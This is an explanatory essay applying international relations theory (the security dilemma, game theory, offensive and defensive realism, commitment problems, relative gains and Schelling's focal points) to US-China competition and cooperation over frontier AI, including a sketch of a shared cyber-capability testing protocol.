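# When Great Powers Compete and When They Cooperate over Frontier AI

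## The question, the parties and the basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Companies in the United States and China do most of that work, and both governments treat it as a matter of national security as well as trade. The two governments compete over frontier AI but have begun to discuss its dangers with each other. Scholars of international politics have long disagreed about how states behave when a technology could determine their security. Some expect states to race for it, while others think shared rules, such as a common way of testing AI models, can let rivals hold back together.

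In November 2026 the US and China both competed and cooperated over AI within a week. On Monday 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule, due to take effect on the 19th, to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American computing power in data centres abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China more than a set amount of computing. On the afternoon the rule was issued, Xi Jinping received Donald Trump in Shenzhen and, according to the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), said the two countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said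 that the presidents' understanding on keeping humans in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Rivals often compete and cooperate at the same time. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientist Kenneth Oye described this mixture in the Cold War and the world economy, listing "arms races and arms control, trade wars and tariff truces", and asked why cooperation appears in some cases and not in others. For frontier AI, the question is which conditions make rivals race and which let them keep to a common rule.

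### The parties

The two governments sign the agreements and write the export rules, but private firms build the models. These firms include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group in China. Britain, Japan and Singapore, among other states, have set up public institutes that test AI models or develop ways to test them, and these institutes could offer the two governments methods, staff or neutral ground.

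Governments and firms can make different choices about how fast to develop AI because they weigh different things. A government has to consider military risk, economic growth and the chance that a terrorist gets hold of a dangerous model. A firm considers revenue and the danger of falling behind its nearest competitor, which for an American lab is often another American lab. A promise between the US and Chinese governments would leave such a lab with much of its reason to hurry.

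Chips are a good example of this gap. Jensen Huang, the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia, repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States, while the Commerce Department was restricting those sales. Meanwhile, data centres in Southeast Asia rented computing power to Chinese customers. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. Governments can also suspect firms of wanting rules for the wrong reasons. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent told a congressional committee that the large labs must not have "regulatory capture", meaning the power to shape the rules in their own favour.

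Domestic actors complicate any agreement between states. Oye pointed out that a government needs control at home to answer a rival in kind, and that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon, even in response to a rival's move. A government that promised restraint on AI would have to make private labs comply.

### Anarchy, the security dilemma and the means of coping with them

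In the study of international politics, "anarchy" means only the absence of any authority above states that could enforce their agreements. A company can sue a supplier that cheats it, but no court can force a great power to keep its agreements. States therefore cannot guarantee that they will keep their word, and Oye observed that fear of a breach can block a deal that would leave everyone better off. Jervis noted in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that even leaders who sincerely want to keep things as they are cannot bind their successors, or their own later selves.

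Robert Jervis wrote about the security dilemma, a situation in which the steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe, so that both arm though neither wants conflict. He observed that a person within a country can put bars on the windows and alarm only burglars. States find it harder to protect themselves without alarming others. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy was unavoidably a threat to every state with a coast to raid or colonies to cut off.

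AI has a close parallel in software security. When Anthropic's Mythos model exposed serious flaws in widely used software in the spring of 2026, American banks hurried to repair their systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. The knowledge that lets a defender fix a flaw also lets an attacker exploit it, and an official in Beijing would have little way of telling from outside which use Washington intended.

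An institution is a lasting set of rules, procedures or bodies that shapes what states expect of one another. It need not have a building or a police force. Scholars have long disagreed about whether institutions matter under anarchy. In *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, Krasner (1982) described a middle position, which he found most fully worked out in essays by Arthur Stein, Robert Keohane and Jervis. It holds that international rules can have a significant effect even under anarchy, but only under restrictive conditions, where states acting separately fail to reach an outcome that would make some better off and none worse off.

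An institution can provide a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for the one solution among several that each side expects the other to expect. If a telephone call drops, both people may ring back at once and get an engaged tone. The habit that the original caller rings back solves this without any discussion. The opposite habit would work equally well if everyone knew it.

Verification is the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement. It requires first that the parties agree on what would count as a breach. Oye's example is the Basic Principles Agreement of the 1970s, a statement of how the superpowers would conduct détente, whose terms Washington and Moscow read so differently that they could not agree on what broke them. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has gaps of both sorts. It appears in no written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US,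 China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, and neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred word for AI.)

### Three games

Game theory reduces a situation to the choices open to each party and how each ranks the results. In the tables below, states A and B each choose between racing (developing AI as fast as possible) and pacing (developing it only as fast as safety work can keep up). The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, with higher numbers being better.

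In the prisoner's dilemma, each state most wants to race while the other paces:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by pacing. This is an enforcement problem because each side would gain by breaking a deal to pace while the other kept it. Both sides know this, so a promise alone changes nothing.

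With no court to enforce the deal, the best-known remedy is repetition. If the two states expect to face the same choice again and again, each can match the other's decision to race or pace, and the prospect of losing future cooperation can outweigh the gain from cheating today. Oye set out the conditions for this. The states must expect to keep dealing with each other, care enough about later rounds and be able to detect cheating, and no single round may change the game for good. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A surprise attack that cripples the victim is close to a game played only once, and so is an AI race if the winner gains a lasting advantage. The states may not care enough about later rounds either. Oye's example of someone likely to discount the future was a political leader in a final term, and Trump has two years left in office, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump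 As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* mentions.

The other remedy is to change the payoffs. A state that buys defensive weapons instead of offensive ones gains less from a surprise attack, and its rival has less to fear.

The trust dilemma differs in one respect. Each state now prefers mutual pacing even to racing alone:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

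This game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's parable in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Neither state wants to race if the other paces, but both may race because pacing alone is the worst result. Jervis noted that a hunter who prefers the stag might still chase the rabbit because he thinks another hunter has misunderstood the plan, cannot control his impulses, or distrusts someone else in the party. With the numbers in this table, pacing is a state's better choice only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to pace.

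Reassurance solves a trust dilemma. Some of it comes from verification, and some from anything that reduces the harm to a state that holds back when its rival does not. Jervis argued that a state that can survive being cheated need not choose at the same moment as its rival and can wait to see what the rival does. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb made this case, believing that the US margin of safety was wide enough to absorb a Soviet lead. The programme's advocates thought a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe.

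It can be hard to tell from outside which of these two games a pair of rivals is in. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money to end up where it started. The memorandum recommended building but did not consider the case in which neither side built, which determines which game Britain was in. If Britain would rather have had no railways at all than be the only one with a railway, it was in a trust dilemma, and a credible Russian promise not to build might have been enough to stop it from building.

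In a pure coordination game, the parties want to do the same thing and need only settle which. Suppose that two states want comparable results from AI tests and must each pick test X or test Y:

| | B uses test X | B uses test Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses test X | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A uses test Y | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Once both states have settled on X, neither gains by switching, so the agreement needs no inspectors or threats. A public announcement or a focal point, such as a test that most laboratories already run, is enough. Agreement is harder to reach if each state prefers its own test, because they may haggle for years over which to adopt, though neither would abandon the choice once made.

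None of the tables fits a conflict in which at least one side prefers a race to mutual restraint. Game theorists call this deadlock. It rules out a bargain on restraint, however good the inspections. Oye repeated the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that scholars who see conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the two sides missed a chance to cooperate. The warning applies to frontier AI. VOA reports that Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence. If he means that he prefers a race to mutual restraint, and he believes the United States will win, a treaty to slow down offers him nothing, though he might still want a hotline.

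### What a shared test would look like

A shared testing protocol is an agreed procedure for testing AI models, covering what is measured, how, by whom and what is reported. Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is much looser than a shared protocol, since each side could learn how the other tests and still test in its own way.

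Suppose the two governments name one danger, a model that gives real help with a cyberattack. Specialists build computer networks that are cut off from the internet and write sixty tasks for the model to attempt on them. The easiest tasks require the model to find a known flaw in a program. Harder ones require it to use the flaw to break in, and the hardest require it to spread from one captured machine to the rest of the network without human help.

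The protocol then specifies which version of the model is tested, whether its safeguards are on, which software tools it can use, how long it has and how many attempts it gets. These settings can strongly affect the result. If one success is enough to pass, a model with a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt will pass about 89 per cent of the time when it gets ten attempts. Two laboratories could therefore accurately report pass rates of 20 and 89 per cent for the same model if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten.

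The score is the share of tasks the model completes at each level of difficulty. If it exceeds an agreed threshold, the developer must act, perhaps by adding safeguards before release. The report names the model and the testers and gives the settings and scores. It omits the tasks because a developer could train a model on leaked tasks, and because attackers could use a collection of working break-ins.

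Choosing ten attempts over five is close to a pure coordination problem, and engineers could probably settle it quickly. Making sure that a firm submits its strongest model is a verification problem. Getting a firm to delay a profitable model that scores above the threshold, while a rival's model goes on sale, is a full enforcement problem, and agreeing on the number of attempts does little to solve it.

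### The conditions

Which game two rivals are in, and whether they can reach the better outcome, depends on several conditions. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane carried over three from Oye's essay: how far interests overlap, how much the future counts, and the number of players. They added that the perceptions of the parties are ["always significant and often decisive"]. For frontier AI, seven conditions matter most:

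- The offence-defence balance, or whether attacking or defending is easier and cheaper with the technology of the day. Where defence is easier, a state that is cheated can recover, and can afford to wait before it reacts.
- The size and stability of the lead. A leader with a wide margin may feel able to slow down, or may see no reason to. Bessent said in May that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead. A lead that is likely to change hands, or to become decisive, creates a commitment problem: a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it.
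- Whether rivals can see what the other does. Satellites can count missile silos, but a training run happens inside a building. Even an accident can look like an attack: a researcher whom The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes saw no clear way for either capital to convince the other that a break-in by stray AI agents was unintended.
- Beliefs about motives. A state that takes its rival to be frightened will try to reassure it, and a state that takes its rival to be greedy will try to stay ahead. Bessent has spoken of whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have the technology.
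- The shared danger. The more both sides stand to lose from AI-built bioweapons, or from systems that escape human control, the worse an unrestrained race looks to each of them.
- How gains are divided. States may care about relative gains, meaning what they get from a deal compared with what their rival gets. A joint test that made both countries safer could still fail if it taught one of them more than the other.
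- How many actors matter. Cooperation gets harder as the number of parties grows, Oye argued, and the count for AI depends on whether one looks at two governments, at the handful of firms with the strongest models, or at everyone who can download a capable model and run it.

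## Theories of when fear drives states to compete

Realism is the school of thought that explains what states do by power and anarchy more than by their ideals or forms of government. Realists agree that states have reason to fear one another but disagree about how much competition that fear causes, and so about how much to expect over frontier AI.

### From anarchy to the pursuit of power

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He was writing early in the atomic age, but he traced the problem to any society of groups with no higher authority over them. Such groups fear that others will attack or dominate them, so they acquire power to protect themselves. This makes the others less secure and compels them to "prepare for the worst". The competition can start even if no group is aggressive, and it continues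 because none ever feels entirely safe.

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz built a theory of the whole international system on this foundation. He left out leaders, ideologies and constitutions, and explained broad patterns by anarchy and the distribution of power among states. Waltz thought states want above all to survive and keep their place. A state that seeks too much power frightens the others into combining against it, so Waltz expected states to balance one another and thought only a limited amount of power was worth having.

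John Mearsheimer removed those limits. His theory, offensive realism, holds that uncertainty about rivals drives great powers to seek as much power as they can. Mearsheimer set it out in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), starting from five assumptions:

- No authority above states can protect them.
- Every great power has some ability to attack. Even an unarmed population has hands that could choke a neck, as he put it.
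- Governments can never rule out an attack by a rival.
- Each state seeks its own survival.
- States are rational, and choose their strategies with the responses of others in mind.

From these he concluded that great powers fear each other, rely on themselves and try to gain power at one another's expense. They seek power because a state cannot know how much will keep it safe in twenty years, when a friendly rival may have become hostile, so the safest course is to become much stronger than everyone else. On this reasoning, Gowan writes in *A Calculus of Power*, a great power that fails to pursue hegemony eventually puts its own survival at risk. Mearsheimer has not softened this view. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) applies it to the past 226 years and the next fifty. India's World's summary of the article, which has the same title, quotes him as writing that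 "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete".

On this reasoning, if AI adds greatly to military and economic power, the United States and China must each try to get ahead, because neither can know what the other would do with a lead. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, likewise say the two countries are investing so heavily in AI because it could amplify a state's power.

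Mearsheimer's theory is weakest where it moves from "intentions are uncertain" to "assume the worst". A rival whose intentions are uncertain may be frightened, and a build-up aimed at a frightened rival can make it more dangerous. How often this happens depends on factors outside his five assumptions.

### Jervis's four worlds

International anarchy has been constant for centuries, yet some periods have been far more violent than others. Jervis attributed part of the difference to whether offence or defence has the advantage, and whether a state's preparations to defend itself look different from preparations to attack.

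Jervis split the offence-defence balance into two questions, one about spending and one about timing. The first is whether a dollar of defence cancels more or less than a dollar of offence. If a state can offset $100 million of its rival's new weapons with $50 million of defences, the rival has a smaller increase to respond to than the one that began the exchange, and the arms race dies down. The second is whether, with the forces already in place, a state does better to strike first or to absorb a blow. If striking first is better, even a state that wants peace may attack during a crisis because it expects its rival to do so.

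When others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, a peaceful state can arm itself without alarming its neighbours. States with no wish to expand can recognise each other, and an aggressor gives warning when it starts to buy the weapons it needs. States can also agree to ban the weapons that are most useful for attack. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga doubted that anyone could draw this line, since whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thought that many cases were ambiguous but not all. A fort is clearly defensive because it cannot be moved into another country. Anti-aircraft missiles also seem defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them, because they protected its troops from aircraft.

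Combining the two variables gives four worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states must act like aggressors, and crises tend to become wars | A security dilemma, but a mild one: states can often meet their needs without threatening each other |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed: peaceful states get warning | Doubly stable |

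Jervis thought the mild security dilemma came closest to describing most of history. He put Europe before 1914 near the doubly dangerous world, mainly because Bismarck's quick victories had convinced its leaders that the attacker would win the next war with few losses. Jervis argued that if they had understood the weapons they already owned, they would have been in the doubly stable world, and Germany and France could both have protected themselves with strong defences.

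Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of offence and defence. Neither superpower could protect its cities, so each relied on its ability to retaliate to stay safe. Missile defences around cities and anti-submarine weapons therefore count as offensive, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is free to attack. Submarine-launched missiles count as defensive, because they are of little use against the other side's submarines.

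### Where frontier AI falls in the table

Analysts largely agree that attack and defence look alike in AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, editors Kreps, Brundage and colleagues describe civilian and military AI as deeply integrated and often functionally identical. Inspectors checking military uses would therefore have to look into a country's economic secrets as well. Contributors Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose that leading states and firms form a cartel to enforce visible differences, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks for military systems. In Jervis's terms, they want to move AI down a row, to where attack and defence can be told apart.

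Scholars disagree about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects warnings that it will favour attackers. AI might help states or terrorists design new biological weapons. It might also locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence possible. Either of these last two capabilities would remove the fear of retaliation that has kept nuclear powers from attacking one another.

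James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the RAND collection that AI probably will not let a state destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon at almost the same moment, using thousands of pieces of equipment that nobody has tested together, while the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive. The defender can add decoys, keep its command systems off any network, or move its submarines into a large inland lake. Even against perfect missile defence, it could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country in advance. Fearon also expects better surveillance and targeting to help defenders in conventional war, because attacking troops have to cross open ground. In cyber operations, an army that suspects hidden intruders in its own systems has less confidence in any complicated plan, which could discourage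 it from starting a war. He allows an exception for a state that could clean its own networks and disable its rival's at the same time.

These authors are partly discussing different technologies. Tests now provide some evidence about whether a model helps attackers break into software today, but what a machine far cleverer than people could do is a separate question. Fearon complains that no policy makes sense if one may imagine any power that physics allows. Rendall and his co-authors answer that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Fearon has the stronger argument about a disarming strike, since every decoy adds to the attacker's task but not to the defender's. His argument does much less to rule out an AI-assisted epidemic, and he names terrorism with weapons of mass destruction as the larger worry.

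Frontier AI therefore sits in the top row, and its column probably varies by use. Leaders may misjudge where it belongs, as they misjudged the military technology of 1914. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that a rival that believes a disarming strike is close could be provoked to attack even if no such strike is possible.

### When restraint is the self-interested choice

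Defensive realism holds that states seek enough security, and compete or hold back depending on conditions. Charles Glaser gave the theory a systematic form in his article *Realists as Optimists* (1994) and his book *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010). He accepted that states live under anarchy and must look after themselves, but denied that this always means competing.

Glaser's theory has three parts. Motives are what a state wants. Some states want only security, while others are greedy and would expand even if they were safe. Material conditions are Jervis's two variables and the state's power relative to its rival's. Information is what each state believes about the other's motives, and what it thinks the other believes about its own.

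A state that wants security compares the risks of racing with the risks of holding back. If it races, it may lose, or it may win and still be less safe because its rival is now more frightened and more inclined to strike in a crisis. The rival will also draw conclusions about the state's motives from its decision to race. If the state holds back, the rival may cheat and pull ahead. Where defence is strong and cheating is easy to spot, that danger is small and restraint serves the state's own interests. Where offence is strong and the rival is probably greedy, Glaser's theory favours racing, as Mearsheimer's does.

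A state can deliberately change the information others have about its motives by sending a costly signal, an action that a greedy state would be much less willing to take than a frightened one. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) explains the logic. A promise of peaceful intentions proves nothing because greedy states can easily make it too. A signal also fails if it requires such a large sacrifice that even a peaceful state would refuse to send it.

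Suppose state A is in the trust dilemma from the previous section, where pacing is the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to pace. A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is frightened and would pace if it expected A to, and a 60 per cent chance that B is greedy and will race regardless, so A races. B then opens its largest data centre to foreign inspectors. A believes that every frightened state would do this, but only one greedy state in four. Out of 100 possible Bs, 40 frightened ones and 15 greedy ones would admit inspectors, so the chance that B is frightened rises to 40 in 55, or 73 per cent, and A can now pace. If greedy states were just as likely to admit inspectors, the chance would still be 40 per cent.

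Kydd's main historical case was Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men without asking for anything in return. The following year he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. A Soviet Union bent on expansion would have been unlikely to do either. A state can also try to reassure an aggressor. Jervis recalled that British leaders, partly because of their views about how the First World War began, thought Hitler had limited grievances and tried to satisfy him.

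Rendall and his co-authors suggest that a government could signal cooperative intentions by sharing ways of keeping advanced AI under control, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would probably make both countries safer, but it is a fairly weak signal. As Rendall and his co-authors note, no state wants its rival to lose control of such a system, so a greedy state would also have a reason to share. Delaying a powerful model or admitting inspectors would require a greater sacrifice and reveal more about a state's intentions.

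### Sudden shifts in power

Good intentions today do not settle what a state will do when it is stronger. Fearon made this point in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which tries to explain why states fight when war is destructive and some peaceful bargain should always leave both sides better off. They may miss that bargain because each has private information about its strength and an incentive to bluff. Another reason is the commitment problem, which is that a state cannot bind itself to honour the bargain once it is stronger.

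A small example, based on Robert Powell's reasoning in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), shows why the speed of the shift in power matters. Two states dispute something worth 1 a year for two years. If they fight this year, the winner gets it for both years, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. State A has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war now, but B is growing stronger, and next year A's chance will be only 30 per cent.

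If A fights now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.5. If A keeps the peace, B can offer it at most everything this year, which is worth 1. Next year B will be strong and will concede only what A could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2. Peace gives A 1.2 at best, so A attacks. B would promise more for next year to avoid war, but A knows that B will have no reason to keep the promise. If A's chance of winning fell only to 70 per cent, peace could give it 1.6, and a bargain would be possible.

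Many people expect AI to cause the dangerous kind of power shift. Rendall and his co-authors describe an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems and one country quickly moves far ahead. They add that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same models and each conclude that it would win a war. Private information and the commitment problem would then both apply, since the two sides could not agree on who was ahead or trust what the leader would do later.

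A higher cost of war makes states less likely to fight. If war in the example cost each side 1 instead of 0.1, A would expect only 0.6 from fighting and would take the bargain. Both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless. They also think officials may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. They are less confident about what would happen if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, over which the two powers might fight anyway.

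In her chapter of the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most dangerous because each state has to guess what its rival has. She defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. She compares the period before it with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. On her account, faster development would shorten this period. Once AGI existed, governments could also use it to work out how a rival would interpret a blockade or a sanction before trying either.

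Kreps's argument depends on development being visible as well as fast. She assumes that governments can observe published test results and the scale of computing, and suggests hardware audits and records of energy use as further evidence. She also concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may put itself at a disadvantage. A race gives both sides more reason to hide their progress. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger because it rewards cutting corners. He notes that the leading American labs' safety policies allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do. Slower development could also provide the visibility that Kreps's proposal relies on for stability.

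### Who gains more

Concern about relative gains can prevent a deal even when nobody would break it. Waltz argued that insecure states ask who will gain more from cooperation before they ask whether both will gain. Joseph Grieco expressed this as a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). A state's satisfaction with a deal is V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k measures how much it minds falling behind. Suppose a joint AI testing programme is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China. If k is 1, American satisfaction is 3 − 2 = 1, and Washington joins. If k is 2, it is 3 − 4 = −1, and Washington stays out, even though the programme would have made the United States safer. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), Mearsheimer cited relative gains and the fear of cheating to explain why he expected little from international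 bodies.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that the argument works best for two states of similar size. Among several states, one that rejects a good deal loses ground to all those that accept it, so the gap with any one partner matters less. Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), asked why states should care about the gap at all. In his model they care only about their own gains, but a partner that pulls ahead may be able to turn its lead into force. That possibility prevents cooperation if states can fight without losing much, but if war would be very destructive, the gap stops mattering and cooperation becomes possible. Keohane and Martin (1995), replying to Mearsheimer, called relative gains a "muddled question".

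For frontier AI, the two replies lead to different conclusions. Two countries dominate the field, which by Snidal's reasoning is the worst case for cooperation. Both have nuclear weapons, which by Powell's reasoning helps, because neither could easily use a modest lead to conquer the other. But a lead in AI might still be useful for spying or economic pressure, and either would harm the country using it much less than war. Washington and Beijing therefore have good reason to consider what the other would learn from each kind of cooperation. Sharing ways to detect bioweapons risks gives away less usable power than sharing tests of how well a model breaks into networks.

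### What a realist has to show

Realism predicts a race over frontier AI only if some further claims about AI are true. The most basic is that a state could use a lead in AI to gain power over a nuclear-armed rival. This matters in Mearsheimer's theory because he treated the ability to escape retaliation as close to domination. If Fearon is right that AI cannot provide that ability, a lead would bring a stronger economy and a better army, which states compete for all the time without staking everything on being first.

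A state can want as much power as possible and still prefer to follow closely behind the leader, so a realist must also show that racing is the best way to get that power. Mueller suggests that China might let American firms reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to use faster. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence at all, and note that Washington has loosened some of its chip controls.

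The risk of losing control of AI complicates a state's decision to compete. A government gains nothing by building a system it cannot control, so even a purely selfish state has a reason to slow down, but only if its leaders believe in the danger and fear it more than defeat. Rendall and his co-authors cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

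A defensive realist must also show that neither side can reassure the other without an unacceptable sacrifice. If inspections or a visible delay could show whether a rival was frightened or greedy, a state that wanted only security would try them before racing. An offensive realist would reply that the rival may turn greedy later. That objection is strongest if a short lead in AI would be permanent, and much weaker if the state that paused could catch up.

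## Theories of when shared rules can coordinate rivals

Two governments that both want restraint still have to agree on what restraint means. They could cap the computing power used to train a model, restrict the abilities a model may have, or set conditions for releasing it, and they could make each rule more or less strict. Realists have written more about whether states want restraint than about how they choose a form of it. The best-known theory of that choice comes from Thomas Schelling, who applied the economics of bargaining to nuclear strategy.

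### How people agree without talking

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes a man and wife who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Each will go where they expect the other to go, so they need a place obvious enough that each is sure the other finds it obvious too.

Schelling put puzzles like this to small groups of people. Asked to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching a partner's answer, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. He told others to meet a stranger in New York without saying where or when. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. In another puzzle, the members of a group could keep any sum of money if they all wrote down the same amount. Of 41 people, 12 wrote $1,000,000, and only three wrote a number that was not a power of ten.

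These answers were prominent, but a good answer also has to be unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who went to a crossroads each picked a different one.

People can coordinate even when their interests conflict. In another version of the coin puzzle, one player got $3 and the other $2 if both said heads, and the reverse if both said tails. Fifteen of the 22 people who stood to get less from heads chose it anyway. If both players had held out for $3, neither would have won anything. In a military version, two commanders each had to draw the line their troops would occupy, and overlapping lines meant a battle. Of 45 people, 28 drew the line along the river, and the other 17 lines were almost all different. Schelling called his sample unscientific, and later experimenters have tested the idea more strictly.

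### Round numbers, precedents and bright lines

Schelling thought that focal points influence negotiators too, even though they can talk to each other. Most negotiations have many possible deals that both sides would prefer to no deal, and each side knows that the other would rather concede a little more than walk away. Something has to persuade both that the concessions will stop at a particular point. A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent and retreats to 50 can hold firm there, but if he retreats to 49, the other side will expect him to keep retreating.

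For the same reason, long arguments over complicated formulas often end in something simple. Governments considered many ways to share the costs of the United Nations relief agency set up during the Second World War, and settled on 1 per cent of each country's national product. An earlier settlement can also give the parties something to agree on, even when it has little bearing on the case, and so can a mediator's suggestion. In one of Schelling's puzzles, a man who had lost $16 and the person who found it had to write down matching claims or lose all of it. All 15 people who tried the puzzle accepted a mediator's proposal of a $5 reward.

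Enemies in a war have few chances to talk, so they depend more on limits that both sides can recognise without discussion. Neither side used poison gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. A rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, but "no gas" needed no explanation. In the Korean War, the 38th parallel and the Yalu River served as such limits.

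Schelling applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. By the late 1950s engineers could build small ones, and some strategists argued that these were just another kind of artillery. He replied that the line between nuclear and other weapons depended on each side's expectation that the other would observe it, not on the damage the weapons did, and that no line between small and large nuclear weapons was clear enough to replace it. He warned that the first use would probably destroy this limit for later wars. He thought an agreement to suspend nuclear tests, or even long discussions about one, would probably strengthen it.

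### What a focal point cannot do

A focal point works when each side wants to do what it expects the other to do. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, distinguished these cases from ones where each side would gain by cheating. He counted product standards and the conventions for radio and air traffic as coordination problems. The superpowers' strategic arms agreements and the International Coffee Agreement, which shared out the coffee market, dealt with the temptation to cheat. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, criticised treating the prisoner's dilemma as the model for every cooperation problem.

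If a race over AI is a prisoner's dilemma, a focal point could make each state certain that the other would pace its development, and each would still do better by racing. If the race is a trust dilemma, a focal point can be enough for both to pace their development, if it makes each state confident that the other has the same rule in mind and will follow it.

The ban on gas involved both problems. Each side had a reason to keep to the ban because it feared gas in return. The same fear could have supported other limits, and the two sides settled on this one because "no gas" was simple.

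In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling considered what to do when an agreement leaves an incentive to cheat. The parties may have to base their deal on something they can observe, even if they care about something else. A politician who buys votes in a secret ballot cannot check how anyone voted, so he may have to pay only if he wins. Two countries that want to keep each other's forces off an island may have to make the island useless to both.

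### When each side prefers its own rule

A shared rule may leave nobody with a reason to cheat and still be hard to agree on, because states can benefit unequally from it. Suppose that states A and B both want comparable results from AI tests, but A's laboratories already run test X and B's run test Y:

| | B uses test X | B uses test Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses test X | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses test Y | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

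In the game that theorists call the battle of the sexes, two states would both rather share a test than use different ones, but each wants the other to switch. If one state can commit to its own test first, for example by writing it into law, the other's best response is to accept that test. If both commit to their own tests at once, they both get nothing.

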